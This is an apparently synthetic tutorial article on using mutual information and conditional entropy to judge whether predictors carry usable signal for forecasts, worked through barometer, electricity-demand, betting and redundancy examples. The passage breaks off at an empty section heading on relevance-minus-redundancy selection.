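# Mutual information and conditional entropy as tests of whether predictors carry usable signal for a forecast

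## Entropy, mutual information and the two kinds of leftover uncertainty

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty that remains. Both belong to information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon wanted to know how much of a message gets through a noisy line. Forecasters now use the same quantities to check, before they build a model, whether a candidate predictor is related to what they want to forecast.

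Screening predictors matters because forecasters usually have many candidates and little data. Xu and Zhao (2023), in *How does node centrality in a complex network affect prediction?*, collected 37 financial series, including commodities, share indices and exchange rates. To forecast one of them, the London gold price, they could use the other 36 as predictors, and they trained each forecast on 1,200 days of history. There are about 30 million ways to pick eight predictors from 36. A forecaster who fitted a model to every such set would be bound to find some that did well on those 1,200 days by luck. Measuring each candidate's connection with the target beforehand could shorten the list, provided the measure captures the right thing.

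Here Y is the target, the quantity to forecast, and X is the predictor, which may be one variable or several taken together.

### A barometer and the next day's rain

Suppose someone records whether the barometer is falling each evening for 100 days, and whether it rains the next day. The numbers are invented.

| | Rain next day | Dry next day | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falling | 20 | 30 | 50 |
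| Barometer steady or rising | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| All days | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Take the shares in the table as the true probabilities. (With only 100 days they would be rough estimates, which is a separate difficulty.) The entropy of the target is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y. Logarithms to base 2 give an answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a certainty has none. Rain falls on a quarter of the days, so H(Y) = 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.811 bits. The barometer falls on exactly half of them, so H(X) is 1 bit.

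Shannon wanted a measure with three properties. It should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of outcomes when all are equally likely, and give the same total when one choice is split into two successive choices. He proved that only this formula, up to a choice of unit, has all three. But he added that the theorem was not necessary for his theory, and that the real justification for the definitions lay in what one could do with them.

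Conditional entropy repeats the calculation separately for each reading of the barometer and averages the results. After a falling reading the chance of rain is 40%, which gives an entropy of 0.971 bits. After a steady or rising one it is 10%, which gives 0.469 bits. Each reading turns up half the time, so the residual target entropy is

H(Y|X) = 0.5 × 0.971 + 0.5 × 0.469 = 0.720 bits.

A falling barometer leaves the forecaster less sure about the next day than before, since 40% is closer to an even chance than 25% is. Shannon showed that knowing X cannot raise the uncertainty about Y on average, although a particular value of X can.

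Mutual information is the drop from the first figure to the second:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 0.811 − 0.720 = 0.091 bits.

That is about 11% of the uncertainty about rain. The barometer does not improve simple guesses of "rain" or "dry", because the best guess is "dry" every day with or without it, and that is right on 75 days out of 100. But the reading changes the probability of rain from 25% to either 40% or 10%, and mutual information measures that change, which a count of correct guesses misses.

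One can also compute mutual information directly from the cells of the table:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

The fraction compares how often a pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the two variables were independent. A falling barometer and rain occur together on 20% of days, against an expected 12.5%. If every pair occurred exactly as often as expected, every logarithm would be zero, and so would the mutual information. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the variables are independent.

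### Two remainders and one word for both

Nothing in that last formula distinguishes the target from the predictor. One could start from the weather and ask how uncertain the previous evening's reading is. On rainy days the barometer had been falling 80% of the time (0.722 bits), on dry days 40% of the time (0.971 bits). Weighted by a quarter and three quarters, these average to H(X|Y) = 0.909 bits, and 1 − 0.909 is again 0.091. So the same shared amount sits inside two different totals:

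H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X), or 0.811 = 0.091 + 0.720

H(X) = I(X;Y) + H(X|Y), or 1.000 = 0.091 + 0.909

In *Taxonomy of Prediction*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) draw the two variables' entropies as overlapping circles. The overlap is the mutual information, and the crescents on either side are the conditional entropies. The three areas together make up the joint entropy, the uncertainty about the pair, which is 1.720 bits for the barometer and the rain.

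Both H(Y|X) and H(X|Y) can be called noise, which can confuse readers of the forecasting literature. Readers used to regression will think of noise as whatever the model cannot explain in the target, which corresponds to H(Y|X). Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, calls this remainder "irreducible" because no forecaster with the same information can remove it. Xu and Zhao instead use noise to mean H(X|Y), the variation in the predictors that is unrelated to the target, and they divide mutual information by it to get an information-to-noise ratio.

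The two are not interchangeable. Subtract one split from the other and the mutual information cancels, leaving

H(X|Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(Y).

The difference between the two conditional entropies therefore depends only on the separate entropies of the predictor and the target, not on how closely the two are related. Here it is 0.189 bits, because the probability of a falling barometer is closer to one half than the probability of rain is.

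One can also change one remainder and leave the other alone. Let the observer toss a fair coin each evening and write the result next to the barometer reading. The predictor now has four equally likely values instead of two, and its entropy goes up from 1 bit to 2. The coin has no bearing on the weather, so the mutual information stays at 0.091 bits and the residual target entropy at 0.720. The predictor noise H(X|Y) more than doubles, to 1.909 bits. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will simply ignore the coin and forecast exactly as well as before. (A forecaster who has to learn the probabilities from 100 days of notes may do worse, because there are now four groups of days to learn from and each is half the size.)

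### Shannon's account of noise

The habit of calling H(X|Y) noise goes back to Shannon's founding paper on information theory, which dealt with both kinds of leftover uncertainty. Shannon considered a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones in equal numbers, and gets one digit in a hundred wrong. The line delivers less than 990 bits of information a second, even though 990 digits are correct, because the receiver does not know *which* digits are wrong. If the output had no relation to the input, half the digits would still agree by chance. Counting correct digits would then give a rate of 500 bits a second, although the receiver could do as well by flipping a coin.

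His own answer was to subtract the uncertainty about the message that remains once the signal has arrived. With errors of one in a hundred this is 0.081 bits per digit, so 919 bits a second get through. He named this remainder the equivocation. If one treats the target as the message and the predictor as the received signal, the equivocation is the residual target entropy, H(Y|X). (Shannon's letters run the other way: his x is the message and his y the signal.)

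Shannon proved that if an observer sees both the original message and the garbled one, and sends corrections along a second line, a capacity equal to the equivocation is enough to remove all but an arbitrarily small share of the errors. A smaller capacity is not enough. For the barometer, other evidence would therefore still have to supply 0.720 bits a day before the forecaster could be practically certain about rain.

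Shannon also writes the rate of transmission as the entropy of the received signal minus its entropy given the message, or "the amount received less the part of this which is due to noise". The part due to noise is H(X|Y) in the present notation, the uncertainty left in the predictor once the outcome is known. A third version adds the entropies of the message and the signal and subtracts their joint entropy, which leaves the information they share.

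So Xu and Zhao's usage has a respectable precedent. But Shannon used the equivocation to measure the information the receiver lacks. His example doesn't show how the two remainders differ, because zeros and ones are equally common at both ends of the line, which makes both remainders 0.081 bits.

The comparison with a telegraph line has limits. On a line, something physical corrupts the signal on its way, but tomorrow's rain does not send this evening's barometer reading. The mathematics still applies because it needs only the joint probabilities of the two. The predictor's leftover variation also need not be measurement error. Some of the barometer's movement will be related to wind rather than rain, which makes it noise for someone forecasting rain, though it might be the most useful part of the reading for someone forecasting gales.

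### Continuous variables and the choice of units

A real barometer gives a number, not a verdict of "falling" or "steady". For a variable with a continuous range of values and a probability density p(x), the formula becomes an integral,

h(X) = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx,

known as differential entropy and written with a small h. It looks like a harmless translation of the discrete formula, but it behaves differently. Shannon pointed out that discrete entropy measures randomness in an absolute way, whereas the continuous version measures it relative to the coordinates one has chosen.

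The differential entropy of a normal variable with standard deviation σ is ln(σ√(2πe)) nats, so it depends on the units of measurement and can be negative. For example, if air pressure is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 hectopascals, its entropy is 3.72 nats. For the same air, the entropy is 1.42 nats if pressure is measured in kilopascals (σ = 1) and −3.19 nats if it is measured in bars (σ = 0.01).

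The rule behind this is short. Multiplying a variable by a positive constant c stretches its distribution and divides its density by c at every point, so −ln p rises by ln c everywhere and the average rises with it:

h(cX) = h(X) + ln c.

Adding a constant to a variable doesn't change its differential entropy. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, raises the entropy by ln 1.8, or 0.59 nats, because the values are multiplied by 1.8. Adding 32 has no effect on it.

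Rounding shows where the dependence on units comes from. Pressure rounded to steps of width Δ is a discrete variable with an ordinary entropy of roughly h(X) − ln Δ. Readings to the nearest hectopascal have an entropy of about 5.4 bits, and readings to the nearest tenth about 8.7. Each further decimal place adds another 3.3 bits, without limit. Nearly all of this extra entropy ends up in the predictor's remainder, because the added detail carries almost no information about tomorrow's rain. Differential entropy omits the term that depends on the step, which sets its zero arbitrarily at the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval one unit long.

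Mutual information avoids these problems. It is the difference h(X) − h(X|Y), and rescaling X by a factor c adds the same ln c to both terms, which cancels. In the equivalent formula based on the ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)), the factor 1/c cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The same holds for any smooth one-to-one transformation, such as replacing a price with its logarithm. Catt notes more generally that the entropies of continuous variables depend on the reference measure used to define the densities, while mutual information does not.

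Changing the units of a variable does not change raw mutual information, although Noguer i Alonso (2025), in *Financial Information Theory*, writes that it "depends on the scale of the variables". Its maximum does vary from case to case, at least for discrete variables, because mutual information cannot exceed the smaller of the two entropies. The barometer's 0.091 bits should be compared with a maximum of 0.811, which would be different for a different target. Noguer i Alonso divides mutual information by the square root of the product of the two entropies, which is reasonable for discrete variables. But his definition also allows differential entropies, which make the result depend on units, and the promised range from 0 to 1 then no longer holds in general. The same concern applies to any ratio that contains a differential entropy, including the information-to-noise ratio. Xu and Zhao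 themselves note that one must compare the uncertainty of continuous variables at the same scale.

### What correlation misses

Most forecasters would begin with the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is simpler. It measures how closely the points on a scatter plot follow a straight line, so it can miss a strong relationship that isn't linear.

Let X take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². For example, X could represent whether a day is colder than normal, normal or hotter than normal, and Y could represent electricity demand, which rises in both kinds of unusual weather. The correlation between X and Y is zero because the rise on one side cancels the rise on the other. But X completely determines Y, so the target's entropy is 0.918 bits, its residual entropy given X is zero, and the mutual information is also 0.918 bits. Mutual information detects the relationship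 because it compares the probabilities of pairs of values with what they would be if X and Y were independent, regardless of whether Y rises or falls as X grows.

In the same example, the predictor determines its target exactly, so H(Y|X) is zero. But someone who knows that demand is high still cannot tell a cold day from a hot one, so H(X|Y) is 0.667 bits, which is a good deal of noise in Shannon's second sense.

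When the two variables are jointly normal, correlation misses nothing. Catt gives the exact link, in nats:

I(X;Y) = −½ ln(1 − R²),

where R² is the share of the target's variance that a linear regression on the predictor explains. With a single predictor it is the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 0.047 nats and one of 0.9 to 0.83. In this case ranking predictors by mutual information gives the same order as ranking them by R², and one may as well use the simpler measure. The two can part company when the variables are not normal.

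*Measuring complexity* (2019) describes mutual information as a general correlation function for this reason, since it covers linear and non-linear dependence alike. Some economists have gone further and put it on a correlation-like scale. *Entropy and Uncertainty Analysis in Financial Markets* (2007) attributes to Granger and Lin, among others, the use of

λ = √(1 − e^(−2I)),

with I in nats. This is Catt's equation turned round, so for normal variables it returns the size of the correlation. On the barometer table it gives 0.345, and the ordinary correlation (counting rain and a falling barometer as 1 and their opposites as 0) is 0.346. For the squared variable it gives 0.85 where correlation gives zero. It falls short of 1, even though X settles Y completely, because a target with two possible values has only so much entropy to share.

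However, mutual information does not measure the direction or shape of a relationship, so a forecaster cannot tell from a figure of 0.918 bits whether demand rises with temperature, falls with it or does both. The forecaster still has to find a model that can follow the pattern. A straight line fitted to these three values has a slope of zero, so it can use none of the information.

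## What theory says about mutual information and forecast error

Under log loss, mutual information is exactly the most that a predictor can contribute to a forecast. In the electricity example, a forecaster who states the correct probability for each level of demand can therefore use all 0.918 bits. For squared error or the share of wrong guesses, theory gives only bounds, and ranking predictors by mutual information sometimes puts the worse one first. All these results assume that the true probabilities are known, and estimating them from data is a further difficulty.

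### Log loss and the largest possible gain

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast that gives rain a 25% chance has a loss of 2 bits if it rains and 0.415 bits if it stays dry. For a continuous target, the forecast density replaces the probability.

Write p(y|x) for the true probability of outcome y after the reading x, and q(y|x) for the probability in the forecast. Multiplying and dividing by p inside the logarithm splits the expected loss in two:

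E[−log q(Y|X)] = E[−log p(Y|X)] + E[log ( p(Y|X) / q(Y|X) )].

The first term on the right is the residual target entropy, H(Y|X). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from the truth, Σ p log(p/q), averaged over the readings. It can't be negative. For any positive number u, ln u ≤ u − 1, so putting u = q/p gives

Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ q − Σ p = 0,

and the divergence is the left-hand side with its sign reversed. It is zero only when q equals p for every outcome. Hence

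expected log loss = H(Y|X) + average divergence,

and the best possible forecast has an expected loss of H(Y|X). A forecaster who ignores X can do no better than state the overall frequencies, by the same argument, and then the loss is H(Y). The gap between the two is H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is the mutual information.

The barometer example shows how much of the gain a forecaster can throw away.

| Forecaster | Chance of rain after a falling reading | Chance of rain after a steady or rising reading | Expected log loss (bits) | Gain from the barometer (bits) |
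|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the barometer | 25% | 25% | 0.811 | 0 |
| Knows the true probabilities | 40% | 10% | 0.720 | 0.091 |
| Overreacts | 60% | 5% | 0.793 | 0.018 |
| Overreacts more | 70% | 5% | 0.873 | −0.062 |

The last forecaster is right that a falling barometer makes rain more likely, but still forecasts worse than someone who never looks at one.

Catt credits the identity to DelSole (2004), who derived it while studying how predictable the climate is, and restates it for forecasting in general. Catt calls the mutual information between the future value and the available data "forecastability", and the share of it that a method obtains the exploitation ratio. The third forecaster in the table has a ratio of about 20%, and the fourth a negative one. A low ratio means that a better method could help. If the ratio is close to 1, only better data can. (A forecaster confined to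 one family of models may face a lower ceiling than the mutual information.)

DelSole's follow-up, *Predictability and Information Theory. Part II*, deals with imperfect forecasts by treating the forecast itself as the predictor and measuring its mutual information with the outcome. A forecast can score well on this measure even if its stated probabilities are wrong. The fourth forecaster still provides the full 0.091 bits, because anyone who has kept a record can learn to read "70%" as 40% and "5%" as 10%. Rescaling or otherwise manipulating a forecast cannot raise its mutual information with the outcome, which for jointly normal variables depends only on the correlation between the two.

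Bowsher and Voliotis (2014), in *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error*, repeat a known argument for log loss, which is that it is the only smooth score that is both proper and local. A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by stating their real probabilities, and local if it depends only on the probability given to what happened. Log loss is also severe, since it is infinite when something the forecaster called impossible happens.

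### How information fades with the horizon

A predictor that helps forecast tomorrow may not help forecast next month, so Catt computes the mutual information separately for each horizon h, the number of steps ahead, and calls the result a forecastability profile.

The simplest case is a series in which each value equals φ times the previous one plus fresh normal noise, known as a first-order autoregression or AR(1). The latest value then contains everything the past has to offer, and the profile in nats is

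F(h) = −½ ln(1 − φ^(2h)).

With φ = 0.3 this gives 0.047 nats one step ahead and 0.004 two steps ahead, so there is hardly anything to forecast after the first step. With φ = 0.95 it gives 1.16 nats at one step, 0.22 at ten and 0.02 at thirty. (Catt's text puts this second series above 0.5 nats through step 10 and above 0.1 past step 30, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

Mutual information need not fall steadily as the forecast horizon lengthens. In *On the Limits of Prediction*, Catt (2026) considers a monthly series with a weak link from one month to the next (a coefficient of 0.5) and a strong link from one year to the next (0.8). The latest value alone carries 0.14 nats of information about the value one month ahead, about 0.0004 nats at six months, and about half a nat at twelve. A forecaster who stopped at the first uninformative horizon would miss the best one, so Catt recommends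 listing every horizon at which the information exceeds a chosen threshold, even if the list has gaps. The theory doesn't determine this threshold, which depends on what an improvement is worth to the forecaster.

The profile also depends on which data the forecaster uses. Suppose a series is forecastable at one to four months and at eleven to thirteen. Adding an outside indicator related to the target six to eight months ahead would raise the number of useful horizons from seven to ten. Summarising the data by averaging, dropping old values or reducing many variables to a few can at best preserve the information, a result known as the data processing inequality. If a forecaster keeps only the last few values, the information lost is exactly what the discarded values would have added to the ones kept.

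Catt concludes that a more complex model is futile at a horizon where the information is close to zero. For log loss, this follows from the identity, because a model can reduce the divergence but cannot change H(Y|X). Forecasters with limited data often gain from dropping predictors, however, because a smaller set makes the probabilities easier to learn, which can outweigh the information lost.

### Nats and squared error

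When the target and the predictors are jointly normal, their mutual information in nats is I = −½ ln(1 − R²). Using the predictors then reduces the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) from the target's standard deviation to that standard deviation times √(1 − R²), which equals e^(−I).

| R² | Mutual information (nats) | Reduction in root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
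| 1% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.026 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.053 | 5.1% |
| 25% | 0.144 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 0.347 | 29.3% |
| 90% | 1.151 | 68.4% |

For weak predictors, each hundredth of a nat of mutual information lowers forecast error by about 1%. Schneider and Griffies (1999), in *A Conceptual Framework for Predictability Studies*, proposed an information-based measure for climate forecasts that reduces to a ratio of root mean squared errors when the distributions are normal.

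Grouping the target into categories loses some information. Climate forecasters often give probabilities for ranges, such as below or above some level, instead of a full density. Tippett (2018) plots the gain in log score for such forecasts when the variables are jointly normal. The gain rises with the number of categories and approaches the full mutual information.

Outside the normal case there is a lower bound. Whatever the distributions, any forecast based on X satisfies

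mean squared error ≥ e^(2h(Y|X)) / (2πe),

with the entropy in nats. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) includes a short proof, which goes as follows for a single target. After a particular reading x, the best forecast under squared error is the average of Y given x, and the error that remains is the variance of Y given x. Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal has the largest entropy, ½ ln(2πe × variance). So the variance after this reading is at least e^(2h(Y|x))/(2πe). Averaging over the readings gives the bound, because the exponential function is convex and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average.

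*Fundamental Limits of Prediction, Generalization, and Recursion* (2020) describes this as the estimation counterpart of Fano's inequality, a bound on wrong guesses covered below, and extends it to other measures of error. *Time-series Random Process Complexity Ranking Using a Bound on Conditional Differential Entropy* (2025) uses the same relation between entropy and error to rank time series by how hard they are to predict, though the ranking is reliable only to the extent that the bound is tight.

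The first step of the proof leaves the actual error above the lower bound if the errors are not normal, and the second does so if the readings differ in how much uncertainty they leave about the outcome. Since h(Y|X) = h(Y) − I(X;Y), an extra nat of information divides the lower bound on the root mean squared error by e, about 2.72, but the forecaster's error need not fall by the same factor.

### Can a little information remove a lot of error?

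Catt claims more for low forecastability than the log-loss identity can support, namely that when it is near zero, no method can materially improve on the baseline "under any loss". The argument rests on Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far a probability can move when the information is small. If the target is normal, Catt is right about squared error, because the floor then implies that R² is at most 1 − e^(−2I). If the target always lies between two limits a and b, there is also a guarantee. *Is the learner or the summary the limit?* (2026), a paper on cosmic-ray detectors, uses Pinsker's inequality to prove that extra information I, in nats, reduces mean squared error by at most

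(b − a)² × I / 2.

For the barometer, with rain counted as 1 and dry weather as 0, the mutual information is 0.063 nats, so the forecast error can fall by at most 0.032. It actually falls by 0.0225, from 0.1875 to 0.165, so the bound is reasonably close.

But the guarantee weakens as the range of possible outcomes grows. Suppose an insurer faces a disaster in one year out of a thousand and gets a perfect warning before each one. The warning and the disaster share only 0.0079 nats, because there was so little uncertainty to begin with. The formula for normally distributed variables would convert this to an R² of 1.6%, yet the warning removes all of the squared error. If the disaster costs ten times as much, the warning removes a hundred times as much squared error, but the mutual information is still 0.0079 nats. Foster and Grassberger (2010), in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information*, use a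 similar construction to show that two variables can have a correlation close to 1 and almost no mutual information. They think this is unlikely to matter in real data except where there are outliers. Someone forecasting crashes or floods may care mainly about outliers, so a screening rule that drops every predictor below some number of nats could drop the one they need.

### Wrong guesses

When the target is a category and the forecaster has to name one, the natural measure is the probability of a wrong guess, Pe. Fano's inequality puts a floor under it. With n categories and entropies in bits,

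H(Y|X) ≤ H(Pe) + Pe log(n − 1),

where H(Pe) is the entropy of an event with probability Pe. One has to solve this numerically for Pe. Catt uses a simpler and weaker form, Pe ≥ (H(Y|X) − 1)/log n, in which the 1 stands for one bit. If there are eight equally likely categories and a predictor supplies half a bit, the simple form gives an error of at least 50% and the full form about 54%. For two categories the simple form is useless, because H(Y|X) is never more than one bit.

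The error of the best possible guess also has an upper limit of half of H(Y|X), given by the Hellman–Raviv inequality. Together, the two inequalities put the error of a forecast that uses the barometer between 20% and 36%. The actual error is 25%, the same as without the barometer.

The gap between the lower and upper bounds on error means that a predictor with more information can still produce more wrong guesses. Frénay, Doquire and Verleysen (2013), in *Theoretical and empirical study on the potential inadequacy of mutual information*, give the example of a doctor who can run only one of two tests for a disease that half the patients have. The first test leaves an error of about 25% to 28%, whichever result it gives. The second test carries more information but leads to more wrong diagnoses overall. One of its results is almost conclusive, but about 81% of patients get the other result,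 and the doctor is wrong about 38.5% of them.

| | Mutual information (bits) | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 0.167 | 26.5% |
| Second test | 0.217 | 31.4% |

Most of the second test's information comes from the minority of patients for whom it leaves almost no doubt. Log loss improves when forecasts go from fairly sure to nearly certain, but the number of errors hardly changes.

To see how often this happens, Frénay and colleagues simulated a million pairs of predictors for each of six artificial problems. Choosing the predictor with more mutual information led to the higher error rate in 0.2% to 4.6% of pairs. They also added predictors one at a time on three real datasets, estimating mutual information from thousands of cases. The choice was wrong at 7.8% of steps for recognising handwritten digits, 2.4% for steering a robot and 0.2% for classifying waveforms. In 95% of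 these real-data failures, the wrong choice lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. In most failures, the two candidates had similar mutual information and similar error rates.

These results are reassuring for ordinary screening, with two reservations. First, the categories were equally or almost equally common in every problem, while forecasters often care about rare events, where the best guess may be the same with or without the predictor. Second, the competing predictors within each simulated problem came from one random family, while a forecaster comparing a steady indicator with an occasional alarm is closer to the doctor's case.

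### When more information comes with more squared error

The same three researchers studied numerical targets in *Is mutual information adequate for feature selection in regression?* (2013). In the first case, the errors have the same distribution at every reading. If that distribution is uniform, Laplace (sharply peaked, with heavier tails than the normal) or normal, a single number sets its width, and the mean squared error is a constant times e^(2h(Y|X)). The constant is 1/12 for uniform errors, 1/(2e²) for Laplace errors and 1/(2πe) for normal errors. When all the predictors being compared have errors from the same one of these families, the predictor with the most information therefore has the smallest mean squared error and the smallest mean absolute error.

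The comparison requires errors from the same family of distributions. At equal entropy, uniform errors have a mean squared error 42% larger than normal errors, so a predictor that leaves uniform errors could provide slightly more information than one that leaves normal errors, yet have a clearly larger error. Frénay and colleagues consider it realistic to assume a common family when the candidate sets of predictors are not too different, for example at a single step of a search.

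Mutual information is less safe to use when errors follow a Student distribution. These errors resemble normal errors but have heavier tails, and a second parameter, the degrees of freedom, controls how heavy, so fixing the entropy no longer fixes the variance. Frénay and colleagues plot three examples that all have an entropy of 0.1 nats. From the parameters they give, the mean squared error is 0.22 with 2.3 degrees of freedom, 0.078 with 5 and 0.072 with 30. Only the first differs greatly from the others, and they regard tails that heavy as unusual unless the data contain many outliers. The differences in mean absolute error are smaller. Overall, they consider mutual information safe to use in most cases, provided one checks what the errors look like.

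They also mention, more briefly, that the variance of the errors may differ from one reading to another, which can cause serious problems. Suppose that Y is normal with variance 100. Predictor X1 always leaves normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Predictor X2 leaves normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 half the time and 3 the other half, and the forecaster can tell from X2 which applies.

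| | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats) | ln 10 = 2.303 | ½ ln(10/0.3) + ½ ln(10/3) = 2.355 |
| Mean squared error | 1 | ½(0.09 + 9) = 4.5 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.80 | 1.32 |

X2 has more information than X1 but more than four times the squared error. Entropy depends on the average *logarithm* of the standard deviation, so cutting the standard deviation from 1 to 0.3 in one half of cases more than makes up for raising it from 1 to 3 in the other. Squared error depends on the average variance, most of which comes from the half with standard deviation 3. Both rankings are correct, but they suit different uses. Someone who must issue a forecast every day and is harmed by large misses should choose X1, while someone who can wait for the days when the standard deviation is 0.3 might well prefer X2.

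A predictor can share a lot of information with a return without reducing the squared error of the forecast. Suppose a market moves up or down by 1% on calm days and by 3% on turbulent days, with all four moves equally likely. A predictor that identifies the turbulent days shares one bit of information with the day's return. It helps forecast the size of the move, but the best forecast of the average return is zero with or without it. A forecaster who screens predictors of a price by mutual information may therefore select predictors of volatility instead.

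### The normal distribution as a floor

If the errors of interest are linear, one might hope that correlation at least gives a lower bound on mutual information. Catt suggests that it does, since the profile for a normal process is a lower bound for any process with the same autocovariances (the covariances between its values at different times). Catt's reason is that the normal distribution has the largest entropy of any distribution with the same variance.

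A series that takes only the values +1 and −1 is a counterexample to this. At each step it keeps its value with probability 0.75 and switches otherwise. Its correlation with its own value h steps earlier is 0.5^h, the same as in a normal AR(1) with φ = 0.5. One step ahead, the mutual information is 0.144 nats for the normal series but only 0.131 for the two-valued series. Hall (2013) proved in *Correlation Distance and Bounds for Mutual Information* that balanced two-valued variables like these have the lowest mutual information possible for a pair of two-valued variables at a given level of dependence.

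The maximum-entropy argument fails because mutual information is a difference between two entropies. Replacing the true distribution with a normal one raises both h(Y) and h(Y|X), and either may rise more. If Y is normal, though, h(Y) stays the same and only h(Y|X) can rise, so the normal value is a lower bound on the mutual information. Bowsher and Voliotis prove that the bound holds if either variable is normal. In a series whose distribution doesn't change over time, the present and future values have the same distribution, so both must be normal for this argument to apply.

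A widely used 2004 paper on estimating mutual information, which Grassberger co-wrote, made the same mistake before Catt did. Foster and Grassberger's paper corrects it and also derives the floor for variables spread uniformly over an interval. At a correlation of 0.519, this floor is 0.152 nats, compared with 0.157 for normal variables. The corrected floor is easy to use in practice because replacing a continuous variable's values with their ranks makes it uniform without changing the mutual information.

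The shortfall in these examples is small, and real variables often lie well above the floor. Foster and Grassberger looked at the activity of one cancer gene and 12,599 other gene measurements in 336 samples. Screening by correlation would have missed two of the other genes, which had rank correlations with the cancer gene below 0.1 but estimated mutual information above 0.3 nats, apparently because the samples mixed two populations of cells.

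### Bets and other decisions

J. L. Kelly of Bell Labs showed in 1956 that mutual information determines how fast a gambler with inside information can increase their wealth. *Entropy-Reducing Properties of Predictive Financial Models* (Macleod and Thomison, 1993) describes this result and extends it to investors.

Suppose that a bettor divides all their capital among the possible outcomes, staking a share b(y|x) on outcome y after seeing x, and that each unit on the winning outcome pays back o(y). One round multiplies the capital by b(Y|X) × o(Y). The average growth rate, measured in logarithms, is therefore

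E[log o(Y)] − E[−log b(Y|X)].

The first term doesn't depend on the stakes. The second is the log loss of the stakes, treated as a probability forecast. The bettor maximises growth by staking in proportion to the true probabilities. Seeing X raises the maximum growth rate by exactly I(X;Y).

If the odds are fair for a 25% chance of rain, a winning unit returns 4 when staked on rain and 1.33 when staked on dry weather. A bettor without a barometer can expect no growth. A bettor with one, who stakes 40% or 10% of their capital on rain depending on the reading and the rest on dry weather, gains 0.091 bits a day, or about 6.5%. Over 100 days, that capital typically grows about 560-fold. The forecaster who says 70% and 5%, and stakes those percentages instead, loses about 4% a day.

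The exact result holds only if the probabilities are known and stable and the odds do not move when the informed bettor places a bet. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (2009) recovers Kelly's figure for independent races, and replaces mutual information with a related quantity when past results matter. *Pragmatic Information Rates, Generalizations of the Kelly Criterion, and Financial Market Efficiency* (2009) finds that mutual information is still an upper limit on the gain in a more general setting. The gain can be below this limit because information may distinguish outcomes that pay the same. Macleod and Thomison add that prices already reflect most of what any model reveals, so only information that other investors lack can earn anything.

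Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, make the same connection for weather forecasts and point out that the log score is not equivalent to the Brier score, the squared error of a stated probability. If a forecaster's users don't bet in this way, the forecaster has no particular reason to expect a predictor's value to be proportional to its information.

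Someone reads the barometer to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and carrying it counts as a loss of 1 unit. If getting wet is a loss of 2 units, they should carry the umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 50%. The barometer never raises the chance that far, so it doesn't help them. If getting wet is a loss of 20 units, they should carry the umbrella whenever the chance is above 5%, which is every day, so the barometer doesn't help them then either. If getting wet is a loss of 5 units, the threshold is 20%. They would carry the umbrella every day without the barometer, losing 1 unit each time, but with it they can leave the umbrella at home after a steady or rising reading, which lowers the average loss to 0.75. The mutual information is 0.091 bits in all three cases.

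## Whether a predictor's information is new and usable

A predictor can share a lot of information with the target and still add nothing to a forecast. The forecaster may already have that information from elsewhere, or may use models that cannot extract it. The mutual information between one predictor and the target doesn't show either problem.

### Information the forecaster already has

Suppose the observer buys a second barometer that always agrees with the first. Each one shares 0.091 bits with the next day's rain, so someone who scores predictors one at a time and adds up the scores would expect 0.182 bits from the pair. The pair still provides only 0.091. The chain rule gives the right total:

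I(X1,X2;Y) = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y|X1).

The last term is the conditional mutual information, H(Y|X1) − H(Y|X1,X2). It measures how much X2 reduces uncertainty about the target for someone who already knows X1, and it is zero for the second barometer. It is also the most that X2 can reduce that person's expected log loss.

If the second barometer instead misreads one evening in ten at random, it alone shares 0.057 bits with the rain. It still adds nothing for a forecaster who has the first barometer, while the first adds 0.034 bits for a forecaster who has only the second. A predictor's value therefore depends on what else the forecaster knows.

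Most real predictors fall between an exact copy of existing information and an entirely new source. Namjoo (2024), in *Bayesian forecasting with information theory*, calculates how much information repeated measurements provide about one normally distributed quantity when each measurement has its own independent error. If the errors have the same variance as the quantity, n readings provide ½ ln(1 + n) nats. One reading provides 0.35 nats and ten together provide 1.20, compared with the 3.47 obtained by adding the information from each reading alone.

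Scores for single predictors can also be far too low. Suppose that on some coast it rains exactly when the wind blows from the sea in summer or from the land in winter, and that all four combinations of wind and season are equally common. Knowing only the wind or only the season leaves the chance of rain at 50%, so each has zero mutual information with the rain. Together they determine it completely, providing one bit of information. A forecaster who drops every predictor with a score of zero would drop both. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or, and information theorists call the extra information from the combination synergy.

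Namjoo gives an identity that covers duplicates and synergy alike:

I(X1,X2;Y) = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) + I(X1;X2|Y) − I(X1;X2).

The last term subtracts the information the two predictors share, and the term before it adds the information they share once the outcome is known. For the identical barometers, the sum is 0.091 + 0.091 + 0.909 − 1 = 0.091 bits. For wind and season, it is 0 + 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

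### Selection by relevance minus redundancy

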